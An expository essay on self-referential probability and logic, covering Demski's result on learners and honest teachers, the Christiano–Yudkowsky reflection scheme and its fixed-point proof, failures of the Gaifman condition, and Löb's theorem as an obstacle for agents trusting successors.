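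No machine can do this, as another teacher-Liar shows. Suppose some machine could, and let D be equivalent to "the machine answers no to D". If the machine answers no, PA can verify the calculation, so PA proves D and the answer should have been yes. If the machine answers yes, PA can verify that too, so PA refutes D and the answer should have been no. An ordinary yes-or-no teacher can get its teacher-Liar wrong and still be right about every theorem of PA, but this machine can't, because PA settles D whichever answer the machine gives.

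Demski was unsure about the first step, because a learner might give positive probability to the teacher listing PA's theorems but zero probability to each particular order. This isn't a problem if each hypothesis is a computer program. There are only countably many programs, so if those that list the theorems have positive total probability, at least one of them must have positive probability.

Simple examples show that a learner can have any three of the properties.

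| Property given up | A learner with the other three |
|---|---|
| Rich hypotheses | Expects the teacher to say only "1 = 1" |
| Belief in honesty | Predicts the teacher's claims but gives every arithmetical sentence 1/2 |
| Minimal consistency | Gives every arithmetical sentence probability 1 |
| Computability | Knows every theorem of PA |

The result may seem surprising, because the teacher described by H is easy to predict one claim at a time. A machine can run through all possible proofs and work out what the teacher will claim next. But it can't work out in general whether the teacher will ever claim a given X, because an X that hasn't come up yet may still come up later. Limiting the learner to hypotheses that are quick to compute doesn't help, since a teacher can repeat "1 = 1" while it finishes a long calculation. Demski compares this to a friendship that is going to turn into a romance,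 where you might predict each next moment well and still not foresee the romance.

Demski also considers the objection that nobody is perfectly honest. As long as the learner gives perfect honesty some probability above 0, the argument still applies to the conditional probabilities P(X | the teacher is honest), and it would be almost as bad if these were uncomputable. A learner could escape by giving perfect honesty probability 0, on the grounds that no observation is completely reliable. He doesn't find this appealing but admits he has no strong argument against it.

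### Is honesty really the problem?

Several commenters doubted that the teacher's honesty mattered much. One suggested that the learner could be mistaken about which sentences are theorems, and might give probability 0.01 to the teacher's claiming some theorem T and 0.99 to its claiming "not T". But a learner with P(H) = 2/3 can't do this. H implies that the teacher will claim T, so the learner must give that claim a probability of at least 2/3, even if it hasn't noticed that T is a theorem.

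A more serious objection was that the difficulty comes from requiring the learner to know now everything the teacher will ever say. If so, the result shows only that a learner can't have a perfect model of the teacher, and much the same would be true if the teacher were dishonest. Demski replied that each of his assumptions is compatible with including a perfect model of the teacher among the hypotheses. The objection also relies on a distinction between what a hypothesis implies and what the learner has worked out from it, which Bayesian probability doesn't make. If a hypothesis implies something, the learner must believe it at once to the same degree.

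The objection still seems right about where the difficulty starts. Steps 1 to 3 don't use honesty, and they already make it impossible to compute the probability that the teacher will ever claim X. This probability is at least 2/3 if X is a theorem and at most 1/3 if it isn't, so computing it would tell us which sentences are theorems. Honesty makes the probability of X itself impossible to compute too. Without honesty, the learner could give every arithmetical sentence probability 1/2, which is easy to compute.

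Demski conceded part of the point. He had framed the result in terms of filtered evidence because he was confused about that subject when he came up with it. He agreed that, as research, it would be better presented as a negative result about making Eisenstat's learner more imaginative. He still thought the result was a problem for the standard Bayesian treatment of filtered evidence.

### What a limited learner can do

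Demski concludes that a learner with limited computing power should use partial hypotheses, which predict some things and leave others open. He points to logical induction, in which many simple trading strategies each check a limited class of sentences for errors. Such a learner gives up some consistency, at least for a time, and doesn't strictly learn by conditioning. He doesn't recommend abandoning the Bayesian method where it works. The method handles the standard puzzles about selective reporting well, and he couldn't think of a convincing everyday case in which it fails.

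One commenter worked out how partial hypotheses might deal with a teacher. The learner answers yes-or-no questions from an examiner, gaining or losing a point each time, and the teacher tells it the answers to various questions. The hypothesis "whatever the teacher will ever say is correct" may be too hard to use, because the examiner might ask about something the teacher won't mention for a million years. An easier hypothesis is that if the examiner asks a question at time t and the teacher answers it by time t + 1000, that answer is correct. A learner that can simulate the teacher then only has to look 1,000 steps ahead.

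Demski found this unsatisfying. From the outside, the learner seems to be doing its best to represent an honest teacher, but it can't consider the possibility that the teacher is perfectly honest. He would prefer a learner that could suspect the teacher is perfectly honest and use approximations to reason about that possibility.

The commenter then changed the example so that the examiner also reveals the right answers. The learner can now handle perfect honesty as a partial hypothesis, which requires only that a question have the same answer whoever asks it. The learner can remember every answer it has heard and also learn to simulate the teacher, without being able to work out everything that follows from the two together, which would again include answers the teacher won't give for a million years.

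Another drawback of the limited version of honesty is that a learner relying on it alone would never get an answer about λ. This version covers only sentences that the teacher asserts within the next 1,000 steps, and an honest teacher never asserts λ. The inference to λ depended on what would follow if the teacher ever asserted it, with no time limit.

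## Can a reasoner be almost exactly right about its own probabilities?

No coherent learner can know all its own probabilities exactly, because exact knowledge would lead to a contradiction about the sentence G, "my probability for G is below one half". But approximate knowledge is usually enough, as when we measure a table to within a millimetre. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 draft by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, proves that a coherent learner can know each of its probabilities to within any positive margin.

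Christiano brought the idea to a week-long workshop at MIRI. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the four spent the week proving that one version after another was impossible or didn't serve their purpose, and found a promising version a day after the workshop was supposed to end. They wanted to apply the idea to AI systems that build their own successors. A mathematical system can prove the soundness only of weaker systems, so a machine that required such a proof would have to make each successor mathematically weaker than itself. According to the post, the theorem doesn't yet remove this obstacle. MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) records that Christiano presented the work at Harvard that October.

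### The reflection scheme

Let T be a consistent theory that includes arithmetic, such as set theory, and add the symbol P to its language. As before, P('φ') is the learner's own expression for the number P(φ). The reflection scheme requires, for every sentence φ of the extended language and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

If the learner gives rain a probability of 0.7, it must be certain that its probability for rain is between 0.6 and 0.8, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. It needn't be certain that the value is exactly 0.7, because every open interval around 0.7 contains other numbers. The fractions that bound an interval may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so the interval from −1 to 0.3 covers every probability below 0.3.

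The scheme has a contrapositive, which uses closed intervals:

if P(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

To derive it, suppose that P(φ) is outside the closed interval [a, b], say above b. Then P(φ) is between b and 2, so by the scheme the learner is certain that P('φ') is above b, and gives probability 0 to P('φ') being in [a, b]. The case where P(φ) is below a is similar. So if the learner gives any positive probability to its probability for φ being in some closed interval, that probability is in the interval.

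This second form addresses a worry that Demski raised when the draft appeared. Tarski's schema for truth combines capture (inferring that φ is true from φ) with release (inferring φ from the claim that φ is true), and many consistent theories of truth keep one and restrict the other. The scheme looked to Demski like capture alone, so the learner's certainty about its own probabilities might mean very little. Christiano replied that the closed-interval form also provides release, except at the endpoints. If the learner is certain that P('φ') is strictly between a and b, then P(φ) is between a and b or equal to one of them.

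The exception at the endpoints is unavoidable. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows this with the sentence ν, which is equivalent to P('ν') < 1. If P(ν) were below 1, the scheme would make the learner certain that P('ν') < 1, and so certain of ν, which contradicts P(ν) being below 1. Therefore P(ν) = 1, and the learner is certain that P('ν') is below 1. If the scheme also worked in reverse without exceptions, this certainty would imply that P(ν) really is below 1, which is a contradiction. The scheme only makes the learner certain that P('ν') is above 0.999, above 0.999999 and so on. These beliefs are all correct, but the learner's certainty that P('ν') is below 1 is mistaken.

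So the learner is certain of ν and also certain that it is not certain of ν. This violates the principle that if a sentence is certain, then it is certain that it is certain, which Cieśliński and colleagues proved inconsistent as an axiom. The learner can't correct its mistake by following the argument in the last paragraph, because that argument uses the scheme, which is a condition on P stated from outside and not one of T's axioms. The learner also can't come to believe the scheme in general, because *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that such a learner gives probability 0 to being coherent and satisfying a version of the scheme stated in its own language.

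### A sentence with a threshold of 0.3

Let S be the learner's version of "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%", so that

S ↔ P('S') < 0.3.

There are three cases.

- Suppose P(S) is below 0.3. By the scheme, the learner is certain that P('S') is below 0.3. This is equivalent to S, so P(S) = 1, which is not below 0.3.
- Suppose P(S) is above 0.3. The learner is certain that P('S') is above 0.3, so it is certain that S is false. Then P(S) = 0, which is not above 0.3.
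- Suppose P(S) is exactly 0.3. The scheme makes the learner certain that P('S') is between 0.29 and 0.31, between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and so on. It doesn't make the learner certain that P('S') is below 0.3, or that it isn't, because an open interval that ends at 0.3 doesn't contain 0.3.

Only the third case is consistent. Since S is equivalent to P('S') < 0.3, coherence requires the learner to give probability 0.3 to P('S') being below 0.3 and 0.7 to it being 0.3 or more. The learner is certain that its probability for S is above 0.2999, but unsure whether it is below 0.3. S is in fact false, because P(S) equals 0.3.

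Closed intervals would bring the contradiction back, even if the scheme had to hold in only one direction. The closed interval from 0.3 to 1 contains 0.3, so the learner in the third case would have to be certain that P('S') was at least 0.3. It would then be certain that S was false, and P(S) would be 0. When a reader asked in the post's discussion whether closed intervals might allow the scheme to hold in both directions, the reply was that the group had tried them a fair bit without success.

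The endpoints also explain how the scheme fits with the earlier proof that a learner can't defer to itself by intervals. The interval principle says that, given that P('φ') is between a and b inclusive, the learner's probability for φ should be too. If a learner satisfies the scheme and P(φ) is strictly between a and b, it is already certain of the condition, so conditioning on it changes nothing. If P(φ) is outside the interval, the condition has probability 0 and the principle doesn't apply. The principle can therefore fail only when P(φ) is exactly a or b. For example, the learner gives probability 0.7 to P('S') being between 0.3 and 1, but conditional on that, it gives S probability 0.

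### What the learner believes about the missing difference

It may still seem strange that, for every positive margin, the learner is certain that P('S') is within that margin of 0.3, yet gives probability 0.3 to P('S') being less than 0.3. If P('S') is less than 0.3, the shortfall 0.3 − P('S') is a positive number. Every positive real number is larger than 1/n for some positive integer n, yet for each n the learner is certain that the shortfall is not larger than 1/n.

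These beliefs are coherent because a proof can use only finitely many of them, and any finite number leaves room for a small enough shortfall. Complete theories with a total weight of 0.3 include the statements that P('S') is below 0.3 and that the shortfall is smaller than 1/n, for each ordinary n. These theories have only nonstandard models, in which the shortfall is a positive infinitesimal. P therefore violates the Gaifman condition. It gives probability at least 0.3 to the claim that the shortfall is larger than 1/n for some n, but probability 0 to the claim that any given finite list contains such an n.

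A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* found a sentence that pushes all the weight onto theories of this kind. It is Schechter's ρ, with the learner's own probability in place of rational probability:

ρ ↔ P('ρ') = 0.

If P(ρ) were above 0, it would also be above some 1/n, so the learner would be certain that P('ρ') was above 1/n. It would then be certain that ρ was false, so P(ρ) would be 0, a contradiction. Therefore P(ρ) = 0, and the learner is certain that ρ is false, which means that P('ρ') is not 0. It is also certain that P('ρ') is below 1/n for every ordinary n. Schechter's argument showed that a learner that satisfies the weak principle of deference for ρ must be certain that it doesn't. Here the same learner satisfies the scheme, and it overestimates its own probability by an amount smaller than any positive fraction.

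One of the draft's authors asked whether any single model could have positive probability, and guessed that none could. A reader confirmed the guess by sketching a proof that no complete theory can. Take any sentence φ with P(φ) above 0, choose a fraction p between one third and two thirds of P(φ), and let

χ ↔ φ and P('χ') < p.

If P(χ) were below p, the learner would be certain that P('χ') < p and would give χ the same probability as φ, which is more than p. If P(χ) were above p, the learner would be certain that χ was false, so P(χ) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(χ) = p. The sentence χ therefore divides φ into two cases, "φ and χ" and "φ and not χ", each with at most two thirds of φ's probability. After n such divisions, any complete theory has probability at most (2/3)ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows.

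A learner that satisfies the scheme must therefore remain unsure about a great many sentences. In particular, its P can't be a weighted average of finitely many complete theories.

### Why such a P exists

S rules out every value except 0.3, but there are infinitely many other such sentences, many of which mention one another. The draft's main theorem is that a single P can satisfy the scheme for all of them.

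The proof starts by separating the learner from the function its beliefs are about. Given a function P, it considers a learner Q that is certain of every true open-interval statement about P but may be quite wrong about its own probabilities. The possible values of Q(S) depend on P as follows.

| P(S) | What Q is certain of | Possible values of Q(S) |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | P('S') < 0.3 | 1 |
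| 0.3 | P('S') is within every positive margin of 0.3 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| above 0.3 | P('S') > 0.3 | 0 |

If P(S) = 0.7, then Q(S) = 0. A third learner that knew Q in the same way would give S probability 1, a fourth would give it 0, and the values would never settle. Only 0.3 can stay the same from one learner to the next. With exact self-knowledge, the middle row would allow only 0, so the possible values would jump from 1 to 0 without passing through 0.3, whereas open intervals allow the values in between.

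The full proof does the same for all sentences together.

1. Let A be the set of all coherent functions on the extended language that give T's axioms probability 1. Each of these functions gives every sentence a number from 0 to 1, so we can treat it as a point in a cube with one dimension for each sentence. A sequence of functions converges if its values for each sentence converge. The cube is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, which here means that every sequence in it has a convergent subsequence. A is compact too, because each coherence condition involves only a few sentences and so survives in the limit. A is also convex: if we average two coherent functions, with any weights, the result is coherent.
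2. For each P in A, let f(P) be the set of all Q in A such that, whenever a < P(φ) < b, Q gives probability 1 to a < P('φ') < b.
3. f(P) is never empty. Any finite number of true open-interval statements about P restricts only finitely many values of the symbol, and each of these values can still be some fraction. T has no axioms about the symbol, so it can't rule these fractions out. All the statements together are therefore consistent with T, since a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them. Some complete theory contains T and all of the statements. Let Q give probability 1 to the sentences in this theory and 0 to the rest.
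4. f(P) is convex. If two learners are both certain of a statement about P, then so is any average of them.
5. f has a closed graph. This means that if P₁, P₂, … converge to P, and Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, and each Qₙ is in f(Pₙ), then Q is in f(P). To see why, suppose a < P(φ) < b. Because the interval is open, Pₙ(φ) is also between a and b once n is large enough. From then on Qₙ is certain that a < P('φ') < b, and therefore Q is certain of it as well.
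6. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem says that a map with the properties in steps 3 to 5, on a non-empty compact convex set, has a point that belongs to its own image. So there is a P in f(P). This P is certain of every true open-interval statement about itself, which is what the scheme requires.

Step 5 would fail for closed intervals. The values Pₙ(φ) could approach b from above, so that their limit was in the interval but none of them were. We could then conclude nothing about what Qₙ was certain of.

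The argument works for probabilities but not for truth because Kakutani's theorem requires a convex set. A function that gives every sentence either 0 or 1 can be coherent, and step 3 uses functions like this. But the average of two different such functions gives some sentences the value 0.5, so the set of them is not convex. Separating P from Q matters for a similar reason. If one learner gives rain 0.2, another gives it 0.8, and each knows its own value, their average gives rain 0.5 but divides its belief equally between a value near 0.2 and a value near 0.8, so it doesn't know its own probability. The functions that satisfy the scheme therefore need not form a convex set, whereas the learners that know about one fixed P always do.

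Kakutani proved his theorem for spaces with finitely many dimensions. The cube has infinitely many, so the proof needs a later generalisation by Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg, which a reader found in a textbook soon after the post appeared.

The theorem shows that a suitable P exists, but it doesn't give a way to calculate one, and there can be more than one. For example, a learner could satisfy the scheme by giving probability 0, 1/2 or 1 to a sentence equivalent to "my probability for this sentence is above 1/2". We can check that each value occurs by restricting A to the functions that give the sentence that value and repeating the proof.

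### What early readers corrected

The authors posted the draft for comments, and one reader noticed that the main theorem was trivial as stated, because it applied the scheme only to sentences of the original language, which lacks the symbol P. To satisfy that version, we can take any model of T, assign 1 to its true sentences and 0 to its false ones, and let P stand for this function. None of these sentences can mention P, so there is no self-reference, just as there is none when we add a truth predicate that applies only to sentences without it. Another reader found that the proof already covered the extended language, and that the authors had merely left out a prime mark distinguishing the two languages. In the extended language, the values 0 and 1 are not enough, because G rules out both.

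The second correction concerns axiom schemas, rules that produce one axiom for each formula. PA has a schema for mathematical induction, and set theory has one that guarantees, for any set and any condition, a set of exactly those members that meet the condition. Because the draft stated T in the original language, these schemas didn't cover formulas containing P. A learner using set theory could therefore talk about the probability of each sentence but couldn't form the set of sentences to which it assigns a probability above 1/2.

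A reader suggested letting T use the extended language. This complicates step 3, because T may now have axioms about the symbol. The reader's final condition was that, for every coherent P, T must be consistent with all the true open-interval statements about P together. Consistency with each statement separately isn't enough, because T might contain an axiom that two of them are not both true. Set theory with the extended schemas meets the condition if it has a standard model, because we can interpret the symbol in that model as any function. Christiano agreed that this looked as if it would work.

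Readers of the *Walkthrough* found a gap in the draft's definition of coherence. The draft had three conditions:

- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ);
- every tautology has probability 1;
- every contradiction has probability 0.

Nobody in the discussion could derive from these conditions that "φ and ψ" has the same probability as "ψ and φ". One reader proposed adding the condition that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, and noticed that this makes the third condition redundant. If φ is a contradiction, then φ, "φ and φ" and "φ and not φ" are all equivalent. The first condition then becomes P(φ) = 2P(φ), so P(φ) must be 0.

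The draft's proof that a coherent P comes from weights over complete theories requires equivalent sentences to have equal probabilities. The proof builds a theory at random, going through all the sentences in order. At each sentence φ that is still undecided, it adds φ with φ's conditional probability given the sentences chosen so far, and otherwise adds "not φ". On average, the conditional probability of any later sentence stays the same from one step to the next. It starts at the sentence's original probability and ends at 1 or 0, so the finished theory contains the sentence with exactly its original probability. None of these corrections affected the main theorem, and the definition of coherence used here doesn't have the gap, because it implies that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities.

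### In what sense this defines truth

MIRI announced the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem and said it seemed to be the first definition of truth expressive enough for reasoning about oneself. The *Walkthrough* quotes the draft's closing sentence, which describes Tarski's result as in a sense "an artifact of the infinite precision" needed to reason about being completely certain.

The theorem replaces the truth value of φ with the learner's probability for φ, and Tarski's truth predicate with P('φ'). The two match for every sentence of the extended language, apart from an infinitesimal error. Every sentence has a value, and the language can express that a sentence has an intermediate value. The draft's criticism of Kripke's languages was that they can't express that a sentence is undefined. Christiano would have preferred exact statements but thought losing them was a minor drawback.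 He said he never relies on exact comparisons between decimal numbers when he writes programs anyway.

The authors hoped to treat sets in the same way. Russell's paradox concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself exactly when it wasn't. In a probabilistic set theory, every condition might have a corresponding set, and the probability that x is in the set would equal the probability that x meets the condition. Russell's set would then be a member of itself with probability 1/2. According to the post, this approach could easily fail.

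This does not contradict Tarski's theorem, because P is not the same as truth. For example, S is false, but P assigns it 0.3. No cutoff turns P into a truth predicate either. In every model, G is true exactly when the symbol's value for G is below 1/2, so "has probability at least 1/2" fails as a truth predicate for G. Tarski's theorem implies that it must fail for some sentence.

P can also be wrong about ordinary arithmetic. Suppose T is set theory with an added axiom saying that set theory is inconsistent. By Gödel's theorem, T is consistent if set theory is. The existence proof applies to T, so there is a learner that satisfies the scheme and is certain that set theory is inconsistent. This learner knows its own probabilities almost exactly, but it assigns probability 1 to a falsehood. The theorem therefore provides something closer to self-knowledge than to truth, and the word "loophole"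 seems too strong to me only if it is read as a claim about truth.

One reader suspected that the theorem covertly relied on a second, richer language, as Tarski's hierarchy does. The draft adds P as a new symbol and proves that a suitable function exists, but it doesn't show that any formula defines that function. Christiano asked whether a formula could, and *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* gives one, found in joint work with Sam Eisenstat. The function it defines is coherent and satisfies the scheme with the formula in place of the symbol P.

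The difficulty is in step 3 of the proof. T has no axioms about a new symbol, but it may prove things about a formula. If T proved that the formula gives some undecided sentence a value below 1/2, and P gave that sentence 0.9, then no coherent Q could be certain of the true statements about P, and f(P) would be empty. Eisenstat and his co-author use a formula that describes a two-step procedure.

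1. Search for a proof in T that the procedure's own values don't meet some finite list of specifications, such as "between 0.8 and 0.9 for φ". If there is such a proof, output values that do meet the list.
2. If there is no such proof, output the values of a P that satisfies the scheme.

If T proved that the values failed to meet some list, the procedure would find the proof and meet the list. T could then, by following the calculation, also prove that the values meet the list, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore can't rule out any list, so f(P) is never empty and the second step has a P to output. The procedure escapes T's predictions in much the same way as Avoider escapes Predictor's. No ordinary machine can carry out the procedure, but one that could also look up which programs eventually halt could calculate the values to any precision.

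The drawback, which the post acknowledges, is that T can prove very little about the values of the P that the formula defines. A commenter thought this didn't matter as long as the learner isn't certain of falsehoods about itself, because it could still observe its own probabilities and condition on what it found.

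## What does approximate self-knowledge fail to give a learner?

A learner that satisfies the reflection scheme knows each of its probabilities to within any margin, but the theorem proves only that a suitable P exists and doesn't give a way to calculate it. A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* asked whether the research might one day assign a probability to a famous open problem in computer science. Another replied that there was no particular reason to think set theory leaves the problem undecided. If set theory does decide it, a coherent P over set theory already gives the right answer probability 1, but we would have to solve the problem to find out which answer that is.

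P is impossible to compute because of its unlimited ability to reason about theorems, not because of the scheme. Requiring less than full certainty wouldn't help, since no machine can assign probability above 1/2 to every theorem of PA and below 1/2 to every sentence that PA refutes. So a learner that a machine can run has to give up some coherence, however well it knows itself.

Readers worked out that the existence proof doesn't depend on the axiom of choice, although it had seemed to. The axiom asserts that certain sets exist without describing them. One can instead find a convergent subsequence in the cube of probability functions by repeatedly dividing the range of values into finitely many parts and keeping a part that contains infinitely many of the functions. Avoiding the axiom removes a philosophical worry, but no machine can finish this procedure.

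### How badly the Gaifman condition fails

A learner that satisfies the scheme violates the Gaifman condition, as shown earlier with the sentence S, which is equivalent to P('S') < 0.3. In the theories that contain S, P('S') is below 0.3 but infinitely close to it.

*Infinitesimal Probabilities* describes one way to construct such values, by treating whole sequences of ordinary numbers as single new numbers. For example, the sequence 0.2, 0.29, 0.299, … can count as one number below 0.3. It is closer to 0.3 than any fixed fraction below 0.3, because the sequence eventually passes that fraction. In the discussion of the 2013 post, a reader suggested that the learner might calculate P by successive approximations, with P('S') standing for the whole sequence instead of its limit. S would then mean roughly that the approximations approach 0.3 from below. The reader admitted that this was rather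 handwavy, but it shows how the learner could know every digit of the limit and still be unsure whether P('S') is below 0.3.

Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, points out that the failure can be as bad as possible. For some formula, the learner is certain that some n satisfies it, yet gives probability 0 to every finite disjunction of its instances. One example uses the sentence ρ, which is equivalent to P('ρ') = 0. The learner is certain that P('ρ') is positive but also certain, for each ordinary n, that it is below 1/n.

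We can at least keep this failure out of ordinary mathematics. The existence proof works for any consistent theory T that includes arithmetic, so we can let T contain every true sentence of arithmetic. The learner then gives these sentences probability 1 and meets the Gaifman condition for every formula without the symbol P. No machine could list the axioms of this T, but the example shows that a learner can have approximate self-knowledge without making mistakes about numbers.

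Cieśliński and colleagues study a system that tries to restore the condition by making it an axiom about the learner's probabilities. The system is consistent but ω-inconsistent, which means that for some formula F it proves "some n has F" while also proving "not F(0)", "not F(1)" and so on for every ordinary number. The axiom was meant to rule this out. Campbell-Moore's own theory can satisfy a version of the condition, but it gives some sentences only a range of probabilities.

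### Sentences with more than one possible probability

The scheme forces P(S) to be 0.3, but it allows the sentence "my probability for this sentence is above 1/2" to have probability 0, 1/2 or 1. Call this sentence η, so that

η ↔ P('η') > 1/2.

η is a probabilistic truth-teller, a sentence equivalent to the statement that P gives it a probability above some threshold. No fourth value is possible. If P(η) were strictly between 1/2 and 1, the learner would be certain that P('η') was above 1/2 and so certain of η, which would make P(η) equal to 1. If P(η) were strictly between 0 and 1/2, the learner would be certain that η was false, which would make P(η) equal to 0.

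*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, a blog post from 2014, reaches the same three values and calls the result unsatisfying because nothing obvious narrows them down. The middle value is possible because, when a function gives η probability 1/2, the true open-interval statements about that function don't settle whether P('η') is above 1/2. So one learner that knows these statements can be certain of η and another can be certain of "not η", and averaging the two gives η probability 1/2.

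Setting P(η) to 1/2 is worse than setting it to 0 or 1. If P(η) is 1, η is true, and if P(η) is 0, η is false, so the learner is exactly right in both cases. If P(η) is 1/2, η is false and the learner is off by 1/2. Some error is inevitable with S, but this one is avoidable and the scheme still allows it.

The diagonal lemma gives us as many truth-tellers as we like, and we can fix their values independently before applying the existence proof. Ten truth-tellers can have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of values, even after we have settled the learner's opinions about numbers, coins and the weather.

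### What happens when the learner learns something

The scheme applies to a learner's probabilities at one moment. A simple calculation, worked out here rather than taken from the draft, shows that the scheme no longer holds after conditioning.

Suppose a learner has P(rain) = 0.3 and is certain that P('rain') is between 0.29 and 0.31. It sees dark clouds and conditions on them, which gives it new probabilities Q with Q(rain) = 0.8. Conditioning on something with positive probability never lowers a probability of 1, so the learner is still certain that P('rain') is between 0.29 and 0.31. If the symbol P is meant to stand for the learner's current probabilities, the learner is now certain of something false about itself.

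The problem is clearer with the sentence G, which is equivalent to P('G') < 1/2. The scheme gives G probability 1/2. If the learner conditions on G, its new probability Q(G) is 1, yet the learner is certain that P('G') is below 1/2. If it conditions on "not G" instead, Q(G) is 0, yet it is certain that P('G') is at least 1/2. Both pairs of beliefs make sense only if the symbol P refers to the old probabilities.

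The learner therefore needs dated symbols, such as P₀ for its probabilities before the observation and P₁ for those afterwards. If G is about P₀, the learner can later become certain of G without contradiction. But it also needs to know its new probabilities approximately, and conditioning can give it this knowledge only if it knew beforehand how it would respond. In the example, it must already have been certain that, given dark clouds, P₁('rain') would be close to 0.8. The existence proof extends to this case if we fix a finite list of possible observations about the world and give each a fixed positive probability. We then require the learner to be certain, given each observation, of the true open-interval statements about its conditional probabilities.

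This doesn't work for every observation. Suppose a teacher tells the learner ω, which is equivalent to "P₁('ω') is below 1/2". After conditioning, P₁(ω) = 1. If the learner also knew its new probabilities approximately, it would be certain that P₁('ω') was above 0.9, and so certain that ω was false. A learner with dated symbols can condition on sentences about its earlier probabilities, but it can't condition on ω and keep its approximate self-knowledge.

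*reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* arose from a more ambitious plan, in which a learner would give positive probability to its own reflection principle so that it could become better at reasoning about itself by repeatedly conditioning. The post's impossibility result rules this out, because a learner can't condition on something with probability 0. A reader asked whether a principle that allowed a fixed margin of error would be safer. One reply recalled that Christiano seemed to have a proof that small margins were impossible too, but the details were missing. The discussion left open whether the margin might vary from sentence to sentence.

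### Actions the learner won't take

A learner that uses its probabilities to choose actions needs to know what would probably happen if it chose each one. In the discussion of the 2013 post, a reader showed how badly this can go. Let J be equivalent to P('J') < 0.1, so that P(J) = 0.1. The learner can choose between two actions:

- action A pays 10 if J is false and nothing if J is true;
- action B pays 5 either way.

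A has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the learner should choose it. But suppose the learner is certain it will choose B. It then gives A probability 0, but the scheme requires only that it regard this probability as smaller than every ordinary fraction. It may therefore take the probability of A to be a positive infinitesimal ε, and the probability of "J and A" to be 0.6ε. The probability of J given A then appears to be 0.6ε/ε = 0.6, so the expected payoff of A appears to be 0.4 × 10 = 4. The learner therefore chooses B, as it was certain it would, and never finds out that it was wrong about A.

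The scheme doesn't prevent this because it controls each probability only to within an ordinary fraction, so the ratio of two infinitesimal probabilities can be anything. Ordinary probability theory has a similar gap, since it leaves conditional probabilities undefined when the condition has probability 0. But the learner has to compare the two actions before it acts, so it can't leave the value for A undefined.

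Another reader had run into similar problems and doubted that one could ask for much more. Suppose we also require the learner's beliefs to satisfy the scheme conditional on A. Then, supposing it chooses A, the learner would correctly see that A was not the best option by its own judgment. But a learner that always chooses the best option wouldn't have chosen A, so the supposition contradicts itself.

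The same reader suggested calculating the payoff of each action without conditioning on the learner's having chosen it. This gives A the correct value of 9. It also makes the non-uniqueness of P seem less of a problem in games. Suppose two drivers share the same P, and each drives on the left if the probability that the other will is above 1/2, and on the right if it is below. The scheme allows P to give both drivers probability 1 of driving on the left, or both 0, or both 1/2. These are also the game's three Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which neither driver could do better by changing strategy alone. The reader believed that every Nash equilibrium comes from some P that satisfies the scheme, but hadn't yet checked the proof carefully. If this is right, a game with several equilibria will also have several possible P. The reader noted as a drawback that classical game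 theory recommends betrayal in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, even though both players would do better by cooperating.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Christiano and his co-authors wanted a reasoner to be able to trust its successors. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains the problem for agents that create others like themselves. If they all reason by proof from the same axioms, trusting a successor means proving that its conclusions will be true, which Löb's theorem prevents.

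Let T be a theory that includes arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can list, and write □φ for "T proves φ". The theorem states that

if T proves "if □φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

According to the theorem, T can prove "if □φ, then φ" only for sentences φ that it proves anyway. One would expect T to prove it for every φ, since it only expresses confidence in T's own proofs. The proof of the theorem uses a sentence K equivalent to "if □K, then φ". Assume that T proves "if □φ, then φ". Then T also proves each of the following.

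1. □(if K and □K, then φ). T proves the conditional inside the brackets from K's equivalence, and can check that proof.
2. If □K and □□K, then □φ. T knows how to combine proofs.
3. If □K, then □□K. A proof of K can be checked mechanically, and T can describe the check.
4. If □K, then □φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. If □K, then φ, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. K, since line 5 is equivalent to K.
7. □K, because T has now proved K.
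8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

When φ is 0 = 1, the assumption means that T proves its own consistency, so the theorem implies that only an inconsistent T can do this. The theorem also applies to the truth-teller for provability, a sentence H that is equivalent to □H. T proves "if □H, then H", so it proves H. The probabilistic truth-teller η does not have a value fixed in this way.

Suppose a machine performs an action only if T proves the action is safe, and it can build a faster machine that follows the same rule. To approve the new machine, it has to prove that whatever T proves safe is safe. For any particular action, this has the form "if □φ, then φ", so the first machine can prove it only if T already proves the action is safe. Each successor would therefore have to use a weaker theory.

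One reader of the 2013 post objected that set theory is far stronger than any practical reasoning requires, so a machine could give up some strength. The reply was that the problem arises even for PA and recurs with every successor. Another reader suggested that the machine could keep its axioms and improve only how it searches for proofs. The machine would then keep its strength, but it still couldn't prove that its successor's proofs are reliable. Limited computing power doesn't avoid the problem either, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with bounded resources.

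### Does the theorem hold for probabilities?

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who took part in a MIRI workshop on the subject, pointed out in April 2013 that Löb's theorem fails when probability replaces proof. The analogous claim would be that a learner certain of "if P('φ') is at least 0.9, then φ" must be certain of φ. Let φ be 0 = 1. A coherent learner gives this probability 0, so by the scheme it is certain that P('0 = 1') is below 0.9. Since it is certain that the condition is false, it is certain of the conditional, but it still gives 0 = 1 probability 0.

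Line 3 of the proof of Löb's theorem no longer works. If P(K) is at least 0.9, the learner is certain that P('K') is above 0.89, above 0.8999 and so on, but not necessarily that it is at least 0.9. Armstrong found that an arbitrarily small loss of precision is enough to stop the proof, which would work without it.

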